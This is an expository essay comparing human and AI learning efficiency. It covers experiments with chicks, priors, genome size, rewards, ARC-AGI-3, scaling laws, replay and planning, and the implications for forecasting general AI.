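Another way to compare an animal and a network fairly is to give both the same experience from birth. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, did this with newborn chicks. The chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week alone in chambers with a single virtual object, which turned through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, one screen showed that object, often from a new angle, and the opposite screen showed an unfamiliar one. The chicks recognised their object from all 11 new ranges of angles, spending more time near it than near the other.

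The researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded 80,000 images from the viewpoint of a simulated animal moving through it. They used these images to train vision transformers, networks that start with no assumption about which parts of an image belong together. The training used no labels, but made the network's internal descriptions of two images more alike if the images came within 0.3 seconds of each other, because successive views usually show the same thing. The transformers recognised the object at least as well as the chicks did. Convolutional networks, which assume that neighbouring pixels are related, scored 7.3 percent higher than the main type of transformer.

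Chicks have complex neurons and an evolved visual system, but on this task they were not visibly more data-efficient than the transformers, which had simple units and random starting weights. This is evidence against the neuron-complexity argument and against the idea that recognising objects quickly requires inherited knowledge of them.

The comparison isn't exact, however. The recording covers about 2.2 hours, but the network went through it 100 times, for a total of 8 million images. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick's brain could learn from about 430,000 images on its first day, or about 3 million in a week. They also trained a simple readout on 11,000 labelled images to turn the network's descriptions into answers. In the main test, these images showed both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. The transformers still performed about as well as the chicks when the labels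 came from only one range, and they did better than chance with no labels.

The chick results are better evidence than the masked games for Gwern's view of how well networks learn from small datasets, but telling two objects apart is much simpler than learning a language.

### Building knowledge into a machine

If people learn quickly because they already know about objects and goals, a machine given such knowledge should learn quickly too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a program called EMPA. The program assumes from the start that a game contains objects that follow physical rules and may pursue goals. Its hypotheses are short descriptions of how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how to win. EMPA uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable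 these descriptions are given what it observes. It also brings together objects that have not yet touched, and simulates possible moves before acting.

The team compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple Atari-style games. They measured efficiency by combining the share of levels completed with the number of steps taken. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, and it did better than people on about two-thirds of the 90. A standard deep-learning algorithm was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

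EMPA received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to see. It also wrote its descriptions in the language that programmers had used to write games of this kind. With ten kinds of objects, that language can still describe 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, but halving the possibilities about 125 times would be enough to find the right one. A network that starts from pixels has a much larger search. EMPA also needed purposeful exploration in addition to this knowledge, and it failed badly on many games when the team made its exploration mostly random. The experiment shows that a machine with suitable priors and good ways of using them can learn about as fast as people, but it doesn't show how a brain or a network would acquire those priors.

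In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to give an ordinary network a prior through training. Their program repeatedly invented an artificial language, usually a simple one, and trained a copy of the network on it. After each round, it adjusted the original network's starting weights so that later copies would learn better. After 25,000 rounds, the network could learn new artificial languages from a few examples. It also outperformed a standard network on some aspects of English, including recursion, where a phrase contains another phrase of the same kind. The final version appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

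Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, object that distilling a prior into a network only gives training a better starting point, whereas a true prior keeps influencing what the network learns. When they trained the network for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had, it overfitted.

They also tested it on a language in which every string has a number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. After ten examples with at most four *a*s, the network correctly predicted where strings ended for up to 51 *a*s. After 100,000 examples with up to 37 *a*s, its limit was only 45. A learner that had the exact rule could handle strings of any length. Still, generalizing from 4 to 51 after ten examples is impressive. The starting weights seem to have provided a useful prior, though not the exact rules that a Bayesian program can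 learn.

### What fits in a genome

Evolution could have prepared the brain in a similar way, with each generation as a round of training. But what it found had to fit in the genome, which has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries two bits:

*3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes*

*AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on Wellesley College's computer science website, puts the size of the genome at about 700 megabytes. Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which would be its size if each letter took up a whole byte. Both figures are too small for the weights of a leading language model, which occupy terabytes. Even a small model with 8 billion parameters needs about 12 gigabytes. A brain with 100 trillion synapses has about 17,000 synapses for every bit in the genome, and the genome also has to describe the rest of the body. A child can grow up speaking any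 language, so any inherited knowledge of language must also work for all of them.

Patel concludes that evolution probably gave people good settings for learning, such as how fast connections change, and good loss functions, which define what the learner tries to improve. The equivalent of training a model's weights would still happen within a person's lifetime. If so, the lack of an evolutionary history can't fully explain why a language model needs trillions of tokens.

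This argues strongly against an inherited list of weights, but weights can also follow a pattern. In a convolutional layer with a million units, each connected to a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, nine numbers can set the weights of all 9 million connections. A general prior can have an even shorter description. A commenter on Knoche's post points to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible computer program and favours short ones. It can learn simple patterns from little data, though it requires infinite computing power.

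Knoche describes a more practical example from 2026, in which Lee and colleagues trained a transformer on 160 million tokens of changing grid patterns, each produced by a simple random rule, before teaching it language. The transformer then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this preparation. Preparing a transformer with ten times as many tokens of web text helped less. A short program can therefore generate useful preparation for language, though the improvement is tiny compared with the gap in learning efficiency between models and children.

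Even if Patel's conclusion is right, evolution could still explain why people need so little data, since they may inherit better settings and loss functions. The genome also specifies how to build neurons, so people could inherit complex dendrites too. The size of the genome doesn't show which of these matters most.

### Innate rewards

Adam Marblestone, who works on neuroscience and AI, argued on Patel's podcast that loss functions were the more important product of evolution. In an animal, they would include innate rewards such as relief from hunger or pain, social approval, and satisfying curiosity.

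The right reward can greatly reduce the number of attempts a learner needs. Suppose a game gives a reward only after ten correct moves in a row, and each move has four options. Random play would succeed about once in 4¹⁰ attempts, or roughly a million. If an inner signal marked each correct move and the player could retry from there, the player would need four tries per move on average, or 40 in all. Curiosity is less precise because it rewards what is new rather than what is correct, but it can still keep a learner from repeating useless moves. Knoche points out that rewards for novelty helped an algorithm called Agent57 beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games, including some where ordinary rewards are very rare.

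Byrnes has written extensively about how to design reward functions, but according to Knoche he doubts that they explain much of the gap. He expects the main difference to be an undiscovered form of learning in which the brain builds a model of the world and uses it to plan. Sutskever's point about mathematics and programming is one reason to share Byrnes's doubt about reward functions, because evolution can't have supplied a specific reward for either subject. General curiosity might help by drawing students to interesting problems in both, but they would still have to learn how to solve them.

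Byrnes also doubts that earlier experience is the whole explanation. He agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's data. But if experience were all that mattered, engineers could let a general learning algorithm spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. That would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla do, so Byrnes concludes no known algorithm can learn this way.

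Knoche replied that existing methods might come closer than Byrnes thinks. He gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing planning agent could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. Nobody has tried this, and two years of driving is still far more than 30 hours.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games, tests how quickly people and AI systems learn something new when both already have some basic knowledge. Each game takes place on a grid of coloured cells and comes with no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

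The games rely on players understanding objects, simple geometry, basic physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things pursue goals. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as core knowledge that all people share and typically acquire before the age of four. The games avoid letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

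*level score = (human actions / AI actions)²*

If the human benchmark for a level is 10 actions, an AI system that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. The benchmark is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. The foundation says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person might not complete them all.

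In March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model took fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100 percent in the second set-up.

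These scores count actions, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game. Earlier training on similar puzzles may also matter. The foundation believes that developers' models had trained on many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests, whether or not the developers intended this. One model used the puzzles' colour code without being told it. The foundation therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 quite different from the public ones.

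With its prior knowledge, however it was acquired, Astra needed fewer moves than a typical person to learn games it had never seen. Nothing suggests that it has anything like dendrites. A network of simple units therefore seems able to learn this kind of task quickly once it has good priors.

### How a model learns from its prompt

A model like Astra doesn't change its weights while it plays. It learns from its prompt, which includes the earlier screens and its own moves. This ability comes from ordinary training. Many texts introduce something new, such as an invented name or an unfamiliar notation, and then use it again. A model predicts such texts better if it can use what came earlier, so training strengthens the weights that let it do so. For each token, the attention mechanism calculates how relevant the earlier tokens are and combines information from them. Over many layers, the model's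 temporary internal values can come to represent the new task.

In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed that attention does something close to a step of training. Suppose a prompt gives two examples, in which an input of 1 has the answer 2 and an input of 2 has the answer 4, and then asks about an input of 3. Ordinary training could fit a weight *w* in the formula *y = wx*. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.2, one step gives:

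*w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2*

The answer for 3 is then 2 × 3 = 6. A simplified form of attention instead multiplies each earlier answer by the match between its input and the new one:

*answer = 0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 6*

The result is the same, but no stored weight has changed. Researchers disagree about whether large language models really work this way.

Learning from a prompt is a reasonable counterpart to an adult's first few hours with a new game or tool, because both learners adapt a great deal of existing knowledge to a few new observations. But the model needs access to what it has already worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its earlier reasoning, with older material compressed. No leading model had got past the first level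 of that game in the official set-up. Some of the very low scores from earlier in the year may therefore have come more from losing earlier reasoning than from slow learning.

The comparison works less well for skills that take months to learn. An adult who has learned the violin can play it again without rereading every lesson, but a model loses what it learned from a prompt unless it saves notes or someone trains its weights. A fair comparison for a lasting skill would have to include the notes or training the model needs to retain it.

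Good priors may explain why an educated adult learns quickly, but not how a child acquires those priors from about as many words as the BabyLM models are trained on. Those models can't reliably learn from prompts.

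## Do brain size, replay and planning explain human data efficiency?

Brain size probably explains only a small part of why people need so much less language data than AI. Under the standard scaling law, giving a well-proportioned model unlimited parameters would cut the data it needs by a factor of seven or eight. Complex neurons would have the same limit if they only acted as extra parameters. The law may fail for huge networks trained on very little text, but nobody has trained one large enough to find out. Replay and planning have helped more, at least in video games. With about two hours of play per game, a network of point neurons now outscores people on more than half of the games in a standard test.

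### How much bigger is a brain?

The human brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses. Patel compares 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model, which makes the brain 20 times as large if one synapse counts as one parameter. Both numbers are uncertain. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, and one is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters. The brain would have only 10 to 30 trillion effective parameters if each neuron had 1,000 synapses, the low end of the usual range. A synapse is also noisy and probably stores fewer bits than a typical parameter, though it may change on several timescales at once.

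Larger models usually learn more from each example, so a brain's size should help it too.

If a mouse or a squirrel learns its way around from very little experience, the reason can't be that its brain is bigger than a leading AI model. A mouse has 70 to 100 million neurons, about a thousandth of a person's 86 billion. At 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, it has at most a trillion synapses, fewer than a leading model has parameters.

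### The most that size can save

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, the team behind Chinchilla, fitted a scaling law that researchers still use as a starting point:

*L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ*

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are fitted constants.

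Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, according to Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. One percent more parameters and one percent less data therefore cost about the same as before. This swap lowers the size term by about *a* percent and raises the data term by about *b* percent. A compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss for its computing budget, is at the point where the two effects cancel:

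*a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ*

The size term is then *b/a* times the data term, and together they come to (1 + *b/a*) × *B/Dᵇ*. With unlimited parameters, the size term disappears. The model can then use a smaller amount of data, *D′*, and still have the same loss, as long as the data term grows to fill the space:

*B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ*

*D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)*

Hoffmann and colleagues found *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, which gives an 8.5-fold saving in data. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit to *a* = 0.348 and *b* = 0.366, which gives a 7.1-fold saving. Patel makes this argument without the derivation, rounds the saving to tenfold, and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

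A brain has a limited number of synapses, so the same law predicts a smaller saving for it. The table starts from Patel's ratio of 20 and then includes hypothetical cases in which dendrites make each synapse worth 10 or 1,000 parameters.

| Brain's effective parameters compared with the model's | Saving with Hoffmann's exponents | With the corrected exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 4.5 | 4.1 |
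| 200 times | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| 20,000 times | 8.1 | 6.8 |
| Unlimited | 8.5 | 7.1 |

Making every synapse 1,000 times as powerful would therefore reduce the data needed by a further factor of only 1.7 or 1.8. The gap in data between a leading model and a child is a factor of about 100,000. If complex neurons explain much of that gap, they must do something other than add parameters, such as supply a better learning rule or a useful prior, and the law doesn't limit how much data that could save.

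Patel says different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. That is true of these two fits, but the formula is very sensitive to small exponents. If *a* and *b* were both 0.1, unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

The limit is also higher for models that are small for the amount of data they use. Developers often train such models deliberately, because a small model is cheaper to run. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median model with 1 to 10 billion parameters now trains on 1,040 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. If 20 is the best ratio, Hoffmann's exponents imply that the size term of such a model is about 2.8 times its data term, and unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of (1 + 2.8)^(1/0.28), or roughly 120. That would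 reduce a 100,000-fold gap to about 800-fold.

Size may matter even more in driving. The computer in many Tesla cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The driver's brain has more than 3,000 times as many synapses. However good its learning method is, a network that small may need an enormous number of miles of driving data to make up for its size.

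### Does the limit hold when data are scarce?

The law comes from models that were mostly trained on each piece of text once. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models trained many times on the same small amount of text. Because the law adds its two terms, it predicts that going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. In the experiments, the large models gained more, because a small model can't make use of all the extra text.

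Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a law in which size and data interact. It predicted the losses at 400 million tokens, which they had left out of the fit, with about a fifth of the old law's error. Huang and colleagues also found that adding the terms made the error about three times as large as in their best formula:

*L = E + [(A/Nᵃ)^q + (B/Dᵇ)^q]^(1/q)*

With *q* = 1, this is the old law. Their fit gave *q* = 3.75, so the loss depends almost entirely on whichever is scarcer, parameters or data. The same derivation gives a maximum saving of (1 + *b/a*)^(1/(*q* × *b*)), which is about 4.9 with their exponents of *a* = 0.112 and *b* = 0.126. Correcting the law's best-known flaw therefore lowers the limit, at least if a formula fitted to models with up to 271 million parameters holds for much larger ones.

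The same study tested something like a more powerful unit. In latent feedback, the network's final internal state for one token becomes part of its input for the next, so the network does more computation with the same weights. Huang and colleagues found that this was equivalent to having about 1.1 to 1.2 times as many parameters. It reduced the unique text needed by up to 47 percent, but only when text was plentiful for the model's size. At the smallest amount of text they tried, 12.5 tokens per parameter, it saved almost nothing. A brain has hundreds of thousands of synapses for every word a person has heard or read. If brains follow a similar law, extra effective parameters from dendrites would help very little, because a brain has so little data for its size.

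### Getting more from the same text

Simply making a model bigger can make it perform worse when data are scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, about as many as Patel's estimate for a whole childhood, with no limit on computation. With the usual settings, models overfitted if they were too large or were trained on the same text too many times. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

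The remedy was much stronger regularisation, a general name for methods that discourage memorising. The team used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the standard one. The loss then fell steadily as models grew:

*L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43*

Here *N* is in billions. A model with a billion parameters already has a loss within 0.05 of the floor, 3.43. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 2.29 times as much text to reach that floor. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of many separately trained models, lowered the floor to 3.17, and they estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. Both estimates are extrapolations to unlimited size. For the models they actually trained, the standard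 method would need 2.09 times as much text to match the best single model and 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble.

The researchers also tried adding a skill, mathematics, to an existing model. A set of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, compared with 39.2 percent for one model trained in the original way on 73 billion. Some of this gain came from correcting a batch size that was too large, which alone raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. The result still casts doubt on Patel's claim that models need huge amounts of data for each added skill.

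The largest data saving in training from scratch comes from *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026). *q0* trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, close to the number of words a child has heard by age 12. The method repeatedly raises the learning rate to push the network away from its current solution, then lowers it so the network settles into a new one, and saves a copy after each cycle. Each new copy learns partly from the predictions of the previous one, and the final system combines up to 128 copies, giving more weight to the most useful ones. It matched the loss of an ordinary method trained on 12.9 times as much text. On three tests of scientific and everyday knowledge, the average data saving was 16-fold.

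Both numbers exceed the limit of 8.5, but this doesn't refute the derivation, which only changes a model's size. An ensemble of eight models without the new techniques had already reduced the data needed by a factor of about ten. Averaging models isn't equivalent to enlarging one because, as Baron and colleagues point out, larger models overfit faster, while adding models to an ensemble usually reduces overfitting.

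How much could size alone still add? Xu and colleagues estimate the loss of an infinitely large, strongly regularised model trained on *U* billion tokens:

*L = 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125*

For 100 million tokens, this gives 3.305. Their model with 1.4 billion parameters, or 14 per token, reached 3.347. By the same formula, an infinitely large model would need 89 million tokens to match it, only 11 percent fewer, so making the model larger would have helped little.

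In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) add an overfitting penalty to the standard scaling law and find that rereading also has a limit, beyond which more repetition makes a model worse. Strong weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70 percent. All these experiments used small models and at most a few billion tokens of ordinary text, so the savings could change at larger scales. Kim and colleagues expect theirs to stay about the same, because as they added text, the loss fell at a similar rate with each method. A constant 5-fold or 13-fold saving would still leave about 20,000-fold or 8,000-fold of a 100,000-fold gap.

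### Gwern's hypothesis

Gwern thinks curves like these may miss what happens in a much larger network. On this view, which Gwern labels speculative, the brain has far more parameters than its data seem to justify, and strong regularisation forces it to look for general rules instead of memorising. Language models memorise far more, so they know a great deal but make strange mistakes.

The idea builds on an effect called grokking. A small network learning arithmetic first memorises all its training examples and gets nearly every new one wrong. If training continues long enough, especially with weight decay, the network sometimes begins to solve new problems because it has replaced its memorised answers with a general method. Gwern suggests that alternating high and low learning rates could "catapult" a huge network out of the memorised solution much sooner.

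This would connect several odd facts about people. We forget nearly everything we read, although we have trillions of synapses to store it in. Children develop in spurts, with periods of confident mistakes, which looks a little like a network whose error jumps whenever its learning rate rises. Sleep might serve as weight decay, since the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi theorizes that synapses grow stronger while we are awake and shrink back while we sleep. Gwern also expects a network of this kind to resist adversarial attacks, because it would have enough parameters to draw smooth boundaries between categories.

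Gwern designed the hypothesis to fit these facts, so its new predictions are a better test of it. One proposal is to train small models on arithmetic and measure their error on only the hardest 0.1 percent of problems. If Gwern is right, this error should fall faster with additional data under the new training schedule, even if the average score is worse at first. The full test would be to train a model with more than 10 trillion parameters on about 100 million words. That is about 100,000 parameters per word, compared with 18 per token for Mandal and colleagues' models.

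Their experiment is the closest thing to a test so far, because it used strong regularisation and a learning rate that rose and fell. The results were good, but they improved gradually, with no apparent sudden change from memorising to understanding, and much of the benefit came from combining models. Gwern can fairly answer that the models were thousands of times too small, but this makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since any failed run might have been too small or too short.

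If the hypothesis is true, it weakens the neuron-complexity argument, because the brain's advantage would come from how many connections it has and how it trains them. A large enough network of point neurons could have as many connections and train them the same way.

### Practising in the head

People also learn when nothing new is happening. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates patterns from recent experience, a process neuroscientists call replay. Programs can do something similar by storing past events and training on them again. With planning, a learner that can predict the results of its actions can also practise situations it has never been in.

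A program of this kind first learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and how much reward will follow. It then tries out actions inside the world model and learns to favor the ones that turn out well. If 1,000 real moves are enough to learn the rules of a game, for example, the program can then practice on 100,000 simulated moves to improve its strategy. But if the world model is wrong, the program may learn a bad strategy.

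EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines both methods. Before each move, it imagines the consequences of a few possible actions and keeps narrowing the choice to the most promising ones. It also goes back over old experience with its latest world model, which can extract better lessons from the same events. The researchers tested it on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 actions in each, or about two hours of play. They scored each game so that random play gets 0 and the human benchmark gets 1:

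*normalised score = (AI score − random score) / (human score − random score)*

The median was 1.29 and the mean 2.43. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games, sometimes by a wide margin. In Demon Attack, it scored about 23,000 points, compared with 2,000 for the human.

It also lost to people by similarly large margins. In Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, it scored 100, compared with nearly 70,000 for people. People beat every deep-learning method in the comparison on nine games: Alien, Amidar, BattleZone, Freeway, Frostbite, Hero, Ms. Pac-Man, Private Eye and Seaquest. Most require exploring a maze, waiting patiently or carrying out a long series of steps before any reward arrives. A world model can't help a program practise for a reward it has never found. People also have an advantage because they recognise doors, enemies and treasure from earlier experience.

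Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned a harder game without playing it. It built a world model from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, then practised only inside that model. It was the first program to learn purely from recordings how to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in the right order. It also did much better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. In a separate test, the world model learned most of what the players' actions do when only 100 hours of the video came with a record of their keys and mouse movements. Still, 2,500 hours is about five months of a person's waking life, far more than most people need to learn the game.

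Both systems consist of point neurons, so they are better evidence than any dendrite experiment for the claim that changing an artificial network can greatly reduce the real experience it needs.

### Does imagined practice count?

Steven Byrnes objects that these results don't make machines as efficient as people, because he counts simulated practice as well as real experience. AlphaZero, for example, learned by playing 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the other 39,999,900 internally, Byrnes would find that interesting but would still care about the 40 million. People who are replaying a memory or thinking through a chess game aren't paying much attention to the outside world, so their imagined practice takes the place of real experience.

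This hardly matters to an engineer with plenty of computing power and little data, and Byrnes agrees that replay is useful in that case. But it matters a great deal when comparing AI with people, because a person can't consciously imagine millions of games. The reply is that much of the brain's simulation may be unconscious and far faster than real time. Byrnes doesn't find this plausible, although a sleeping rat's hippocampus does replay routes several times faster than the rat ran them.

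If a brain replayed experience at ten times normal speed for eight hours every night, it would get 80 hours of practice on top of 16 waking hours, or six times as much in total. That would help, but it is far less than 100,000 times. Unconscious planning could add more if the brain ran many simulations at once or skipped details, as people do when planning a trip without imagining every step. Nobody has measured how much of this planning the brain does.

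Repetition also helps less than new experience, at least for language models. Huang and colleagues found that four passes through a text helped as much as one pass through between three and four times as much new text. In their formula, endless rereading would help at most as much as new text 7 to 28 times the length of the original, depending on how much text the model has for its size. They tested only up to four passes, so the upper end is a guess.

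Language models can do something similar to imagined practice by training on generated text. Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters generate new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of this and the original 200 million tokens. The second model was better than the first, and about as good as they expected an infinitely large model to be without the generated text. Another method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, trains a model on how related documents differ and then has it write new ones. This produced up to 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought. Neither method relies on a stronger model to write the new text, though the second uses a separate model to find related documents. Ordinary training therefore seems to miss some of what a model could learn from a text.

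### What each explanation predicts

These explanations are compatible, since the brain could be large, replay its experience and have complex neurons that help with both. But they make different predictions about artificial networks.

| Explanation | What should happen | What experiments have found |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Bigger networks of point neurons need less data | True with strong regularisation, but the benefit soon levels off |
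| Gwern's hypothesis | Huge, strongly regularised networks begin to generalise much better | Gradual gains in small models; no test at the proposed size |
| Replay and planning | Networks with a world model need less real experience | Large gains in games, with failures where rewards are rare |
| Neuron complexity | Dendritic networks need less data than equally large ordinary ones | No clear test that varies the amount of data |

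Planning has the best results, but it explains some human abilities better than others. It suits learning to drive or play a game, where a learner chooses actions and sees what happens. It's harder to see how planning would teach a five-year-old which "is" to move when forming a question. Replay might help by giving the child more practice with each sentence, but models in the BabyLM challenge are also trained on the same text repeatedly and still do poorly on such questions.

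An obvious next experiment is to train a system like Mandal and colleagues' on the BabyLM text and test it on those questions. If it answered them as well as a child does, it would show that point neurons, with better training, can learn this part of grammar from as many words as a child hears. If it failed, and larger versions failed too, size and repetition would become less likely explanations, and there would be more reason to test dendritic units the same way.

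## Should the remaining gaps change forecasts of general AI?

The gaps are a reason to expect general AI somewhat later, mainly because some jobs offer little data to learn from. The complexity of neurons adds little to the expected delay. Even if we multiply estimates of the brain's computation by a thousand to account for that complexity, a human lifetime involves only about twice as much computation as the largest known training run. AI systems have begun to settle famous mathematical problems and complete paid freelance projects even though they learn less efficiently than people do.

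### Three routes to a forecast

To get from a gap in learning to a date for general AI, a forecaster also needs a view on what it would take to close the gap or get around it.

If closing the gap in learning efficiency takes more computing power, forecasters can estimate when it will close from how fast computing power grows. If it takes a discovery that nobody has made, they have little basis for an estimate, because the discovery could come next year or in fifty years. Developers may never need to close the gap, though, because they could train AI on far more data than any person receives.

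Neuron complexity mostly supports the claim that general AI needs more computing power. If each neuron does the work of many simple units, a machine that imitates a brain needs more computation. Complexity supports the claim that general AI needs a discovery only if it gives the brain a better learning rule or a useful prior, and then researchers would at least know where to look. Complexity is no reason to think that the bypass will fail.

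### The computation in a lifetime

One way to forecast AI is to estimate how much computation a brain performs while growing up, and to treat that as enough to train a machine with the same abilities. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second provides the brain's speed. Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) used such estimates to predict when AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so a lifetime of learning comes to:

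*10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations*

If complex neurons make the brain's work a thousand times greater, the total is 10²⁷.

That allowance is roughly what it would cost to imitate every neuron with the smallest network known to work. The smallest ELM neuron that matched the simulated rat cell has 5,329 parameters and updates every millisecond. At two operations per parameter, imitating all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take:

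*86 billion × 5,329 × 2 × 1,000 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second*

This estimate is probably too high for cells of that type, because most of the brain's neurons are much smaller than the rat cell. The same calculation with the original network that imitated the cell, which had about 10 million parameters, gives 1.7 × 10²¹. A better imitation of the same cell therefore lowered the estimate by a factor of nearly 2,000 in two years.

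The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures. It also estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, doubling Grok 4's total to reach 10²⁷ takes about five months, and the whole thousandfold allowance is worth:

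*ln 1,000 / ln 5 ≈ 4.3 years*

Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that slower rate, a thousandfold increase takes 5.8 years. Even if a brain performs 10²¹ operations a second, its lifetime total would be 10³⁰, which is 5 to 6.5 years of growth beyond Grok 4. That is a real delay, but much shorter than the century Dettmers had in mind.

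The strongest models don't always use the most computation. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including those for reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that the largest Claude models could still have used more.

Complex neurons could affect the cost of running AI more than the cost of training it. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A machine that needed 10¹⁸ operations a second to think at human speed would occupy about 1,000 of them. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour per chip, it would cost $2,000 an hour to run, which is more than all but a few jobs pay. But this applies only to a machine that has to imitate the brain's neurons, and existing models already do a lot of skilled work without doing so.

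### Counting the same difficulty twice

The lifetime total multiplies the brain's speed by a human amount of experience, so it already assumes that the machine learns as efficiently as a person. A language model receives about 100,000 times as many words as a child. A forecaster who includes that factor as well as an allowance for complex neurons counts the same difficulty twice.

| Assumptions | Multiple of 10²⁴ | Total operations |
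|---|---|---|
| Simple units, human amount of data | 1 | 10²⁴ |
| Complex neurons, human amount of data | 1,000 | 10²⁷ |
| Simple units, language model's amount of data | 100,000 | 10²⁹ |
| Complex neurons, language model's amount of data | 100 million | 10³² |

According to the neuron-complexity argument, complex neurons make learning efficient. Anyone who accepts this can count the computation for complex neurons or for the extra data, but has no reason to count both. The total of 10³² makes sense only if general AI needs complex neurons for something else, such as raw capability, and still learns inefficiently. That view is possible, but it gives up the argument's original explanation of human learning. Mistakenly counting both also makes a large difference to forecasts, because going from 10²⁷ to 10³² takes about seven years at fivefold annual growth.

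Cotra didn't make this error when she used a human lifetime, but some of her other estimates could lead to it. They base a model's size on the brain's computing power, then use experience with artificial networks to estimate how much data a model of that size needs. Raising the brain estimate to account for complex neurons would raise the estimated training computation without giving the model any of those neurons' supposed benefit.

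Actual language models use far less computation than the 10²⁹ in the table, because they do much less work on each word than a brain does. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 74,000 times Patel's estimate for a childhood, but it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By the usual formula, its main training run took:

*6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations*

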